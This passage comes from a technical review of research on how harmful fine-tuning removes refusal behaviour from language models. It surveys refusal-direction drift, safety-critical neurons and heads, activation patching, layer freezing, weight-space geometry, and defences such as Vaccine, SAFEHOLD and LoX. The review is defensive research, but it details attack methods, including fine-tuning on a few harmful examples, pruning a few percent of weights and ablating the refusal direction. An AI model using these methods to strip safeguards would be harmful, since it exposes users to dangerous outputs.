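The last column gives a different kind of evidence. After task training alone, removing Llama's new direction eliminated 65% of its remaining refusals, nearly the same share as in the original model. The mechanism still worked, but fewer harmful prompts engaged it. That fits the override explanation, and it also fits a partial reversal that weakened the signal reaching the mechanism. With written answers the share fell to 6%, even though the new direction still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. Refusal had come to depend on something else, perhaps another direction or another layer. (The negative figure for Mistral means that refusals increased slightly. That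 model refused only about nine of the 60 test prompts, so the figure carries little weight.)

These experiments used one layer per model and no harmful task data. They show that rotation of the refusal direction and compliance don't always occur together, but not how closely the two are related under a harmful attack. They also track the refusal direction rather than the positions of individual prompts' representations. The direction can rotate a lot whether prompts keep or lose their component along the original direction.

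### Cause, symptom or by-product?

Apart from the final unembedding matrix, weights affect a model's answer only through its activations. So if an attacked model complies with a prompt it used to refuse, a change in its activations is almost certainly responsible. Researchers still disagree about whether the drift they have measured is that change or only accompanies it. Defences that limit drift offer a test, because if drift causes compliance, limiting it should also reduce compliance.

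Limiting how far the representations move overall has had mixed results. During safety training, the Vaccine defence adds to the hidden vectors the small disturbance that most increases the loss, and trains the model to give safe answers anyway. The vectors then drifted less during later fine-tuning. When 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, the model gave unsafe answers 48.2% of the time, compared with 55.2% after ordinary safety training. But it was also safer when none of the data was harmful, at 42.4% against 48.6%. Vaccine's rate barely changed when 5% of the data was harmful, but between no harmful data and 20% it rose by 14.2 percentage points, more than the ordinary model's 11.4.

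Vaccine did almost nothing against wholly harmful data. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* reports an average attack success of 93.9% with Vaccine and 95.1% with no defence. Another method, SBR, which anchors hidden states near the output to those of the aligned model, lowered the average to 73.1%. On the cybersecurity test, attack success with SBR ranged from 40.9% for a Qwen model to 97.0% for Mistral. The comparison doesn't include drift measurements for either defence, so it doesn't show whether limiting drift fails to protect the model or these defences failed to limit drift under a heavier attack.

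Restraining only the refusal component works better. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, tracked three models during instruction training on reasoning and dialogue data. The refusal direction turned steadily, and most sharply in the early stages. They then added a penalty to the training loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum \left| r^\top x_t - r^\top x_0 \right|,$$

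where $r$ is the original refusal direction and $x_0$ and $x_t$ are the hidden vectors for the same training token at the start and at step $t$. The sum runs over layers and over the tokens of the answer. A moderate $\alpha$ reduced both the rotation and the loss of safety without hurting the task. A larger one protected safety further but interfered with learning. Du and colleagues conclude that drift is one of the causes of lost safety.

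Asif and Amiri tested a similar penalty, which discourages edits only along the refusal directions. As they strengthened it, the final magnitude of the refusal component rose from 0.68 to 0.96 of its original value, attack success fell from 0.41 to 0.07 (the level before fine-tuning), and a score for ordinary usefulness fell slightly, from 0.781 to 0.749. This is good evidence that fine-tuning had to make edits along those directions to produce compliance. They varied the strength of the penalty, the layer and the number of directions, but a penalty on an equal number of unrelated directions would be a valuable control. If that control worked nearly as well, the benefit would come from restricting the training in general.

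Constraining a model's outputs can also affect its representations. SAFEHOLD, the defence proposed in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, trains the model to keep the aligned model's first-token probabilities on eight harmful prompts and to complete a written refusal to each. It puts no constraint on hidden vectors, but it reduced the rotation of the harmfulness direction from 54.4° to 20.4°, while average attack success fell from 95.1% to 23.1%. Training that maintains refusal evidently also limits how far the representation moves, so a small rotation after a defence does not prove that limiting the rotation protected the model.

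Moving a model's activations along the right direction is enough to make it comply with harmful requests, even without fine-tuning. Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction, and their models complied. The SAFEHOLD team pushed one coding model's activations away from refusal, and attack success on 30 requests rose from about 10% to 63%.

On this evidence, the loss of the refusal component is probably part of how the changed weights lead to harmful answers, while much of the total movement is a by-product of training. Rotation of the refusal or harmfulness direction is harder to classify, since it can accompany either more refusal or less. A more decisive test would be to restore the missing component in an attacked model and check whether refusal returns. These measures also don't show whether the representations of harmful prompts move back towards their positions in the pretrained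 model, or whether attacks that use rewards instead of written answers would move them the same way.

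## Which layers, attention heads and neurons are altered most?

Harmful fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, but many of those changes may have nothing to do with refusal. Researchers use three measurements to find the parts that matter. The update norm, $\lVert W_{\text{attacked}} - W_{\text{aligned}} \rVert_F$, is the size of the change in a weight matrix. Ablation switches off part of the aligned model, usually by setting weights or activations to zero, to test whether refusal depends on that part. Patching activations from the aligned model into the attacked one shows which changes caused the loss of refusal.

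The layers and neurons whose weights change most are not necessarily the ones that matter most for refusal. A layer may change a lot because the model is learning the style of the training answers. A neuron essential for refusal may keep exactly the same weights throughout the attack, yet stop activating because changes in earlier layers have altered its input.

### The parts that carry refusal

The best-known ablation study is by Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. Working with Llama-2 chat models, they estimated how much the loss on written refusals would change if a given weight became zero:

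$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}\left|\,W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|.$$

Removing the highest-scoring weights destroyed safety, but it also cut the 7B model's average accuracy on six ordinary tasks from 0.58 to about 0.35, because writing sensible text depends on many of the same weights. The team therefore computed a second score on ordinary instructions and spared every weight that ranked high on both. Removing the remaining high-scoring weights, less than 3% of the model's total, pushed attack success close to 100% while accuracy stayed above 0.5.

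Wei and colleagues call these weights "neurons", although each is a single entry in a matrix. Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, instead removed whole units, each consisting of all the weights for one input or one output of a matrix. Removing 1.3% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's units raised the share of harmful prompts it complied with from 18% to 84%. With a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message), the share rose only from 3% to 19%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was more fragile. Removing 1.4% of its units raised the share from 29% to 93% without a system prompt and from 2% to 80% with one.

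Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, compared MLP neurons in models with and without safety training. In the notation of *SafeSeek* (2026), a neuron with key vector $k$ gets the score

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{harmful}}\left|\,\sigma(k^\top x_{\text{safe}}) - \sigma(k^\top x_{\text{base}})\right|,$$

the average difference between its activations in the two models on harmful prompts. By intervening on about 5% of neurons, Chen and colleagues restored 90% of safety performance. This 5% is not comparable to Wei and colleagues' 3%. It is a set of neurons sufficient to bring safety back, and it overlaps heavily with the neurons important for helpfulness, which Wei and colleagues deliberately excluded. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, use a narrower definition,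 counting only neurons that activate for harmful requests and stay dormant for harmless ones.

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, scored attention heads by the effect of ablating them and found a similar concentration, with most heads scoring low and a few scoring high. Ablating the heads their method selected made both Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b less safe, though Vicuna was not very safe to begin with.

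However, a head whose activations distinguish harmful from harmless instructions does not necessarily control refusal. Wei and colleagues trained a probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-2-7B-chat, and more than half of the probes separated harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. For the same loss of ordinary ability, removing the heads with the most accurate probes damaged safety less than removing the weights that the team's scoring method had isolated.

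Heads and neurons also seem to have different functions. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) points out that an MLP neuron cannot compare tokens at different positions, so it must transform a safety signal already in the residual stream. This argument is strongest when harm depends on a combination of words, since a neuron could still respond to a single dangerous word at its own position.

### Does a late gate decide the answer?

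Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, used causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a particular component. They paired harmful prompts with nearly identical harmless ones, such as requests for a tutorial on making a bomb and on making a book. In six Qwen and Llama models of up to 7 billion parameters, they replaced a component's activations on the harmful prompt with its activations on the harmless one. With $P_h$ and $P_s$ for the next-token probabilities on the harmful and harmless prompts, and $P_h^*$ for those after the replacement, the indirect effect is

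$$\mathrm{IE} = \lVert P_h - P_s \rVert_1 - \lVert P_h^* - P_s \rVert_1.$$

A positive value means the replacement moved the output towards the harmless one. The effect was near zero in the middle layers, positive in the late layers and negative in the last layer. It came mainly from late MLP blocks, and most attention blocks contributed almost nothing. Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that early layers register whether a prompt is harmful, late MLP blocks produce a signal, and a sparse set of neurons in the final layer acts as a gate between refusing and complying.

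The evidence for the gate is weak. In most of the models, the effects of small blocks of neurons showed no statistically significant peak in the late layers, and tiny effects everywhere fit a diffuse mechanism at least as well as a sparse one. Four of the six models were pretrained models without instruction tuning. The late MLP effect was about 0.15 in both the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version, so it probably reflects something learned before safety training, perhaps just the difference between harmful and harmless subject matter.

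The layer results are also hard to reconcile with the stated method. If two prompts have the same length, replacing all the hidden states at any one layer with those from the harmless prompt should reproduce the harmless output exactly, because the later layers have no other input. The effect should be equally large at every layer and never negative, so the experiment must have replaced less than the description implies. Ganguli and Moraffah did not test an attacked model, so their results cannot show what harmful fine-tuning alters.

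### The changes that cause the loss of refusal

In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested attacked models with all three kinds of measurement. They fine-tuned six aligned models from four families on up to 100 harmful examples. They then ran the aligned and attacked versions side by side and replaced the attacked model's entire hidden state at one layer with the aligned model's, for the prompt and every token of the reply. They call the first tested layer where this patch restores at least half as many refusals as it does at the last layer the transition depth.

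In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, patching an intact hidden state into the attacked model at layer 12 restored refusal on at most 5% of harmful prompts, while patching at layer 15 restored it on 77 to 91%. The layers above 15 still had their attacked weights, so the changes there were not enough to prevent refusal on most prompts when those layers received an intact state. The damage that prevented refusal had built up by layer 15, but patching can't assign it to one layer because the hidden state carries the combined effect of every layer up to that point.

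Patching in a state from a harmless prompt restored refusal on at most 10% of harmful prompts. A state from a different harmful prompt restored about half of the refusals when patched into the middle layers and nearly all of them at layer 27, where the model seems to represent a fairly general decision to refuse.

Lee, Lee and colleagues could not have located the transition from update norms or by ablation. When they raised the number of harmful examples from 50 to 100, the bulk of the weight change shifted to deeper layers in all four models where they measured it, but the average transition depth stayed the same. The last layer that writes the refusal direction in the aligned model, which they identified by ablation, was above the transition in two models and below it in two.

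In the main experiments, the attack changed only attention weights, but refusal fell almost to zero. An attack can therefore disable refusal without changing the weights of the MLP neurons that Chen and colleagues identified. Those neurons may still activate differently, as the toxic neurons in GPT-2 did after DPO.

Lee, Lee and colleagues also tried restoring only the missing refusal component. In Llama, adding back the aligned model's refusal direction brought refusal to 37% at best, compared with 92% before the attack. In Qwen2.5-14B, one version of this repair brought refusal to 98%, but the model also refused 66% of plainly harmless prompts. In OLMo-2-13B, restoring the hidden state along the single direction that best captured the difference between the aligned and attacked models brought refusal back to between 82% and 100%. In Llama and Yi, the same procedure had at most 39% of the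 effect of patching the whole state. The loss of one component therefore explains nearly all of the damage in OLMo-2-13B, but much less of it in Llama or Yi.

All six models still mostly recognized harm after the attack. A probe trained on the aligned model still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones in the attacked version, with AUCs from 0.75 to 0.995. But the scores of all prompts had shifted together, so the probe's old threshold classified no more than 60% of prompts correctly in 49 of 72 tests. New probes on three pretrained models separated the same prompts almost as well (0.907 to 0.944) as probes on the corresponding aligned models (0.946 to 0.976). This supports Guo and colleagues' view that most of the separation exists before safety training.

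### Freezing the parts that carry safety

If an attack had to change the parts of the model responsible for safety, freezing those parts during fine-tuning would stop it. Wei and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B-chat by freezing increasingly large shares of the weights, starting with those most important for safety. They fine-tuned the model on harmless Alpaca examples and counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack.

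| Share of weights frozen | Attack success, 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing weights helped substantially only when the model was fine-tuned on ten examples. With a hundred examples, the model lost most of its refusals even when two thirds of its weights were frozen. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism.

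Li and Kim report the opposite, that freezing 7.5% of a model's components preserves its safety while it learns new tasks. The results may differ because Li and Kim froze whole units. When only scattered weights are frozen, training can still change a neuron's output through its other weights. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and differences in training could matter as much.

Findings about safety layers also conflict. In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) identified a band of consecutive middle layers that is crucial for distinguishing malicious queries from normal ones. They found the band by analysing how vectors vary through the network, then located its edges by observing how scaling weights affected the model's tendency to refuse too much. Freezing the band largely preserved refusal during training on ordinary instructions or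 on backdoored data, which teach a model to misbehave when a hidden trigger appears.

Lee, Lee and colleagues repeated the test on four models with published safety layers, but used 100 openly harmful examples. Refusal rates fell from above 92% to between 0 and 19%, and freezing an equally wide band of layers elsewhere gave similar results. In each of their own six models, they then froze every layer up to the transition depth they had measured (18 of 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B). Refusal rates ended at 3% or less in all six.

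The two teams' results are compatible, because the protection from freezing layers depends on how much harmful data the model is trained on. After training on five harmful examples, the unprotected Llama refused at most 5% of harmful prompts, while the model with its first 18 layers frozen refused 91 to 96%. With the last 18 layers frozen instead, the refusal rate was only 16 to 24%. The measured region therefore matters for a very small attack. But the protection had collapsed by 25 examples, once training could remove refusal through the unfrozen layers.

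Freezing Llama's first 18 layers also moved the damage, shifting the transition from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28. Some upward shift was inevitable, because the two models are identical in the frozen layers and patching there changes nothing, but the transition did not have to land about ten layers above them. Freezing only the first six layers left the transition at layer 15. In the other five models, the new transition was two to nine layers above the frozen layers, and in two of them the gap was only two layers, so the evidence for relocation is strongest in Llama.

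These experiments rule out a strong version of targeted reversal, in which an attack must undo safety training's changes in every layer. When an attack was confined to Llama's upper layers, the lower layers were frozen and kept their safety training, yet the model stopped refusing. The attack may have reversed the safety update in the upper layers, or overridden a signal that the lower layers still produced. An unrestricted attack could work differently.

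The frozen layers kept some influence. Lee, Lee and colleagues also used Llama-Guard, a model that classifies replies as safe or unsafe, to judge the answers. Freezing reduced unsafe replies from 89–95% to 23–63% in OLMo-2-13B, but only from 94–98% to 89–92% in Llama. Across the six models, safe replies with no standard refusal phrase rose from 7% to 30% of the total. Two thirds of these included a legal or ethical warning. When asked for a program to steal company data, one attacked Llama model only repeated the request and added that it was highly illegal, a reply that would count as a complete loss of safety if only refusal phrases were measured.

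Several newer defences leave every layer trainable but limit the direction of the weight change. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) describes methods that remove the part of a training step that conflicts with safety.

### How far the findings carry across model families

Researchers have found small sets of safety-critical parts in several models, but the locations found in one model do not transfer well to others. Most of the ablation evidence comes from Llama models and Vicuna, a fine-tuned Llama, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their results might differ in models with other training data. The depth varies widely even when the same method is applied to several model families. After 100 harmful examples, the average transition was 47% of the way through the network in Tulu-3-8B (another Llama derivative), 53% in Llama-3.1-8B, 65% in Qwen2.5-14B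 and 81% in Yi-1.5-9B.

Model families also differ in which layers an attack can succeed by changing. When Lee, Lee and colleagues trained only the last four layers, refusal collapsed in five of the six models but stayed at 57 to 69% in OLMo-2-13B. In Qwen2.5-14B, this attack removed nearly all refusals, yet Llama-Guard rated at most 2% of the replies unsafe. Training only the first four layers left refusal at 0 to 32% and made 50 to 95% of replies unsafe across all six models. The attack did not need to alter the middle layers in any of them.

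All of these attacks used supervised training on a single harmful dataset. Lee, Lee and colleagues left out Mistral-7B because it refused only 16 to 18% of harmful prompts before any attack.

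## What does the loss of safety look like in weight space?

Attacks can disable refusal by changing quite different layers, so a list of altered layers is a poor description of the overall change to the model. Another approach is to treat all the weights as one long list of numbers. A model with 8 billion weights is then a point in a space of 8 billion dimensions, and training moves that point. If harmful fine-tuning is a targeted reversal of safety training, it should move the point in the opposite direction from safety training.

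### The cosine test

Let $\theta_0$ be the weights before safety training, $\theta_A$ the aligned model's weights and $\theta_H$ the attacked model's. The safety update is $s = \theta_A - \theta_0$, the attack update is $h = \theta_H - \theta_A$, and the cosine of the angle between them is

$$\cos(s,h) = \frac{s \cdot h}{\lVert s\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert}.$$

If an attack moved the weights in exactly the opposite direction to safety training, the cosine between the two changes would be −1, even if the attack covered only a tenth of the distance, because the cosine ignores length. Unrelated movement would give a cosine extremely close to 0, because the space has so many dimensions. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the typical size of the cosine between two random directions in $n$ dimensions as $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, which is about 0.000009 for 8 billion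 weights. A measured cosine of −0.01 would be small, but still about a thousand times larger in magnitude than expected by chance.

A targeted attack could also have a cosine with $s$ far from −1. Suppose the part of $s$ that produces refusals accounts for 1% of its squared length, and the rest affects tone and format. An attack that cancelled only the refusal part would have a cosine of $-\sqrt{0.01} = -0.1$. So a value near −1 would show that the attack reversed $s$ as a whole, but a small negative value is ambiguous.

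In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) made a related measurement with harmless data. They took the direction from the aligned weights back to the pretrained ones and compared it with the loss gradients of individual examples from Dolly, an instruction-following dataset. Over all the weights, the cosine similarities were about 0.006. That is hundreds of times the random baseline, but gradients are far from random, so the baseline is easy to exceed. They then kept only the 1,000 weights that alignment had changed most in a given part of the network, where chance would give about 0.025. In the last layer of a Qwen2.5 model, examples with large gradients averaged 0.119 in one attention matrix and 0.276 in another. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the values ranged from −0.098 to 0.104, depending on the matrix. In the middle layers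 of both models, the values were close to zero.

Training moves weights against the gradient, so under Bach and colleagues' definitions a positive cosine means that the first step leads slightly away from the pretrained model. They instead treat the positive values as preliminary support for reversion. The signs are also mixed in Llama, which makes it even harder to draw a general conclusion.

Ponkshe and colleagues did compare harmful fine-tuning with alignment, using a measure of overlap. For each weight matrix they took the strongest output directions of the two updates, as the columns of $Q_s$ and $Q_h$, and computed

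$$\frac{\lVert Q_s^\top Q_h \rVert_F^2}{\min(k_s, k_h)},$$

where $k_s$ and $k_h$ are the numbers of directions. The result is 0 for perpendicular sets and 1 for identical ones, and random sets would average $\max(k_s,k_h)/d$ in $d$ dimensions. Harmful fine-tuning and alignment overlapped more than random sets would. However, harmful fine-tuning overlapped even more with training on mathematics, and in no layer of any of the five models was the overlap between harmful fine-tuning and alignment the largest of the three pairs.

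This counts against wholesale reversal, with two reservations. The measure ignores sign, so an attack that exactly reversed the safety update and one that doubled it would both score 1. The harmful and mathematical runs also started from the same aligned model and used the same training settings, which alone may make their updates similar.

### The safety basin

Peng and colleagues explored the surroundings of four aligned models by adding random noise to their weights. They drew a random direction $d$, scaled it in each layer $i$ to the size of that layer's weights, and moved the model along it in steps:

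$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_A + \alpha\,\hat{d}, \qquad \hat{d}_i = \frac{d_i}{\lVert d_i\rVert}\lVert\theta_i\rVert.$$

At $\alpha = 0.1$, the noise in each layer is a tenth as long as the layer's own weights. Each model answered 80 harmful requests at every step in $\alpha$, and attack success was measured by counting the replies that contained no refusal phrase. Attack success barely changed over a range of $\alpha$ around zero, called the safety basin, then rose almost vertically. The models still wrote fluently beyond the basin's edge, so broken text without refusal phrases doesn't fully explain the rise. Scores on knowledge tests instead peaked at the unperturbed model and declined gradually on either side.

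The sharp edge may be partly due to the safety measure, which only records whether a reply contains a refusal phrase. If noise steadily weakened the model's preference for refusing, at a similar rate for most requests, most replies would lose their refusal phrase at about the same value of $\alpha$.

Harmful fine-tuning easily moved the models out of the basin. After ten examples, Llama-2-7B-chat complied with 85.2% of 520 harmful requests and Vicuna-7B with 89.2%. Peng and colleagues also saved Llama-2 after each of five passes through 100 harmful examples and plotted these versions on a map of the basin. Each pass moved the model further from its starting point, and eventually out of the basin. When they mixed in 100 safe examples, the model stayed inside.

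A safety basin is the region of weight space where a model is safe, so saying that an attack drags a model out of its basin only describes the loss of safety. The basin's width depends on direction, so a basin that is wide in the random directions *AsFT* (2025) uses in its formal definition can be narrow in the direction that fine-tuning takes.

Harmful fine-tuning can remove refusal with a much smaller weight change than random noise because the model has so many weights. Noise of length $L$ typically has a component of only $L/\sqrt{n}$ along any one direction, where $n$ is the number of weights. For 7 billion weights, $\sqrt{n}$ is about 84,000. If refusal depends on relatively few directions, nearly all of the noise lies in directions that don't affect it. Harmful fine-tuning follows the gradient of a loss that falls as the model complies, so it changes the weights in directions that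 make compliance more likely.

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B kept an average safety score of at least 0.9 under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 on every weight. Over 7 billion weights, that noise has a total length of about 250. The paper uses this result to derive a guaranteed minimum of safety after fine-tuning, which weakens as the weights move further. The guarantee can cover only tiny moves, because once the weights have shifted by a total distance of more than a few times 0.003, the noisy copies of the old and new models hardly overlap, and the safety of one group implies nothing about the other. The basin, or the region of weights where the model stays safe, is therefore at least 250 units wide for typical noise, but the guarantee runs out after roughly a hundredth of a unit in the worst direction.

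Peng and colleagues also moved Llama-2-7B-chat in a straight line towards the pretrained Llama-2. Close to the chat model, safety held along this line too. A short step directly back therefore does little harm. If ten harmful examples move the weights only a short way, they must be using a more efficient direction than the whole of the original update. (That update includes instruction training as well as safety training, so the efficient direction could still be the safety part of it.)

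The basin can shrink before a model becomes obviously unsafe. Peng and colleagues score basins with VISAGE, the average safety margin over random perturbations, where higher is safer. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 harmless Dolly examples. When they picked examples with medium-sized gradients, VISAGE fell from 78.5 to 65.5 and attack success rose from 2.1% to 5.8%. With the largest gradients, VISAGE fell to 48.8 and attack success reached 18.4%. It is less clear whether a high score protects a model from openly harmful data. Llama-2 scored higher than Vicuna and held up slightly better, but this compares only two models, and both ended up complying with most requests.

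### Strengthening a few directions

If refusal does depend on few directions, strengthening the safety update along them might protect a model. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, tested this on a Llama-2-7B model they had aligned with DPO. They used singular value decomposition to split the update to each weight matrix into pieces ranked by strength. Adding the six strongest pieces per matrix to the pretrained weights was enough to bring the attack success rate within one percentage point of the fully aligned model's.

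Their method, low-rank extrapolation (LoX), adds an extra helping of those pieces before anyone fine-tunes the model:

$$W_{\text{LoX}} = W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W + \alpha\,\mathrm{Proj}_k(\Delta W).$$

Here $\mathrm{Proj}_k$ keeps the part of the update along its $k$ strongest output directions. With $k = 6$ and $\alpha = 1.25$, that part becomes 2.25 times as large. This method requires no access to the attacked model, unlike repairs that add a safety vector back after an attack. The table gives attack success after fine-tuning on five datasets.

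| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary aligned model | With LoX |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 11% | 0% |
| Alpaca (instructions) | 32% | 9% |
| Dolly (instructions) | 52% | 7% |
| Identity shifting (an obedient persona) | 84.3% | 42.3% |
| Pure Bad (openly harmful) | 63% | 9% |

The model learned mathematics almost as well as before, with 36.5% accuracy compared with 37.1%. The protection was less reliable in other models. In a Llama-2 model aligned on about a third as much data, LoX raised the success rate of the identity-shifting attack from 69.3% to 81.3%. In Mistral-7B, it lowered attack success after fine-tuning on Alpaca by only three points. Too large an $\alpha$ made the model produce nonsense, and this happened at smaller values when Perin and colleagues extrapolated the whole update.

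Perin and colleagues also mapped attack success around the Llama-2 model, with the extrapolation direction on one axis and the average fine-tuning direction on the other. Without LoX, the model sat in a narrow valley close to the edge of the unsafe region. LoX moved it to a wider, flat area. This is compatible with the broad basin that Peng and colleagues found, because they used random axes rather than the directions that matter for safety.

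Perin and colleagues take their results as evidence that fine-tuning counteracts the strongest directions of the safety update. They measured the share of the total change since pretraining that lies along those directions, and found that it fell after fine-tuning, most of all in the models that lost the most safety. But the share can fall without any cancellation. For example, a safety update with length 3 along those directions and 4 outside them has a total length of 5 and a share of 0.6. If fine-tuning adds a perpendicular change of length 12, all of it outside those directions, the total becomes 13 and the share drops to 0.23, while the original 3 is unchanged. The success of LoX doesn't show whether fine-tuning cancels the refusal signal or overrides it, because a stronger signal would take longer to cancel and would also be harder to override.

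### Can a harmless update bend towards harm?

Fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens safety, even though training on an unrelated task should almost always miss the relevant directions in weight space if safety depends on only a few. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that training starts out missing these sensitive directions and then curves into them.

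They measure sensitivity with the Fisher information matrix $F$, which describes how fast a model's output probabilities change as its weights move. For a small move $\Delta\theta$ away from the aligned model, the loss of safety is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta.$$

If a few directions carry nearly all of $F$, only the part of the move that lies along them does much damage. Now let $g$ be the gradient of the new task's loss. In the idealised case of continuous gradient descent, the position after training time $t$ is

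$$\theta(t) - \theta_A = -t\,g + \tfrac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g + O(t^3).$$

The $-t\,g$ term is movement in the initial direction, which may be perpendicular to every sensitive direction. The $t^2$ term appears because the gradient changes as the weights move, and this term can point in a different direction.

A two-dimensional case makes this concrete. Let $x$ be a harmless direction and $y$ a sensitive one, and let the new task's loss be $-x - cxy$. At the origin the model can improve only by increasing $x$. Once $x$ is positive, increasing $y$ helps as well, so the path bends:

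$$x \approx t, \qquad y \approx \tfrac{1}{2}ct^2.$$

If the safety loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda y^2$, it grows as $\tfrac{1}{8}\lambda c^2 t^4$. Doubling the training time doubles $x$, quadruples $y$ and multiplies the safety loss by sixteen. This fourth-power law would make a collapse look sudden even though nothing abrupt had happened.

The law requires that a few directions carry nearly all the sensitivity, that the task's gradient start almost perpendicular to them, and that the curvature of the task's loss push the path towards them with at least some minimum strength $\gamma$. The third condition is an assumption, and a task that doesn't meet it can leave safety intact, although Springer and colleagues call the resulting damage inevitable. They also assume smooth losses and an aligned model that already matches its safety targets perfectly, though they say weaker versions of that last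 assumption are enough. The law covers only early training. If the starting gradient overlaps the sensitive directions by a small amount $\varepsilon$, their lower bound on the drift is roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma t^2 - \varepsilon t$, which is useful only after $t = 2\varepsilon/\gamma$.

The law can fail even when all three conditions hold. The formula with $F$ treats the set of safe weights as flat (in the example, the $x$ axis). Suppose the safe weights instead form the curve $y = \tfrac{1}{2}cx^2$. Nothing changes at the origin, and all three conditions still hold, but the path now follows the curve and almost no safety is lost. Springer and colleagues treat changes in the sensitive directions along the path as a minor correction, but here the change is as large as the drift.

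The law probably doesn't apply to openly harmful data, because its gradient should overlap the sensitive directions from the start. Springer and colleagues discuss this case briefly. With that overlap, the drift grows in proportion to $t$ and the safety loss as $t^2$, so doubling the training quadruples the damage. The curvature argument applies mainly to accidental damage from harmless data.

Springer and colleagues' experiments test parts of the theory but not the law itself, since neither of the two main ones tracks safety loss against training time. In one, they estimated $F$ for the MLP matrices from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions dominated. Some concentration was inevitable, because 100 gradients can span at most 100 of the 4,096 dimensions they used. In the other, they fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and calculated how strongly each resulting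 weight update overlapped with $F$. With full fine-tuning, the overlap was higher for most of the datasets that damaged safety, but not for one set of apparently harmless instructions that raised Llama's harmfulness score from 1.11 to 3.70 out of 5. With LoRA, overlap had no clear relation to harm, even though openly harmful data raised Llama's score to 4.89. They suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions, which an $F$ computed before fine-tuning would not include.

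Harmless training did not always do damage either. Llama's score was 1.11 before LoRA training on mathematics or on dialogue summaries, and 1.10 after. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, adapted small models to medicine, law and finance, and attack success in the safety-aligned ones rose by an average of only 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1.

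### Does any direction belong to safety alone?

LoX and the collapse theory both assume that safety depends on a small set of directions in weight space. A defence that filters out harmful changes works only if those directions affect nothing but safety, which LoX and the collapse theory don't require. Ponkshe and colleagues tested for directions that affect only safety and found none.

The share of the harmful update's squared length that fell along the alignment update's strongest directions was about the same as for random directions, and the same was true of training on mathematics. If harmful training worked by cancelling the alignment update, its changes should have been concentrated along those strongest directions. Ponkshe and colleagues then fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples and removed the part of the change that lay along the top alignment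 directions. Harmfulness and the gain in mathematics fell at about the same rate. They obtained similar results layer by layer in a small Qwen model, and in a small Llama that they had safety-trained with DPO.

The figures don't rule out a partial preference for alignment directions. In Llama-2 7B, harmful fine-tuning raised the harmfulness score from 1.74 to 3.41. Keeping only the part of the weight change along the top quarter of alignment directions produced 36% of that rise, compared with 10% for random directions. For mathematics, the corresponding shares of the gain were roughly 40% and 30%. The top directions therefore had a bigger advantage for harm than for mathematics in this model, although the opposite was true in Llama-3.2 1B. The test with updates from safety data alone is also weaker than it sounds, because that training added little safety and its updates are therefore unlikely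 to reveal directions specific to safety. The safety-tuned Llama-2 still scored 3.54 for harmfulness, compared with 4.27 for the pretrained model.

The absence of a safety subspace can be reconciled with the work of Wei and colleagues, who destroyed refusal by removing less than 3% of Llama-2's weights and left most other abilities in place. Ponkshe and colleagues searched for a subspace among the directions that singular value decomposition extracts from an update. Each direction generally mixes weights from across a matrix, so this method can miss a scattered set of important weights. For example, suppose only the diagonal entries of a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix matter, and they matter equally. They make up just 0.1% of the entries, but the decomposition gives 1,000 directions of equal strength, and the "top" ten contain 1% of the total, the same as ten chosen at random. The method can likewise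 miss sparse weights that a model needs for generating harmful content.

The two experiments also test different things. Wei and colleagues deleted weights from a finished model, which shows what refusal relies on, while Ponkshe and colleagues filtered the changes made by later training, which shows where that training has its effect. Refusal can rely on a small, separable set of weights even if harmful fine-tuning changes the model along directions that every kind of training uses. That would also explain why the model still lost its refusals when Wei and colleagues froze the weights most important for safety.

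## What shows up when the aligned and attacked models are compared directly?

In most of the measurements so far, researchers chose something in advance, such as the refusal direction or the safety update, and tracked how an attack changed it. In model diffing, they instead compare a model before and after training, then work out what the differences mean. This could reveal changes that nobody thought to look for, but researchers have mostly used it on models that learned something other than to stop refusing.

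### Three ways to compare two models

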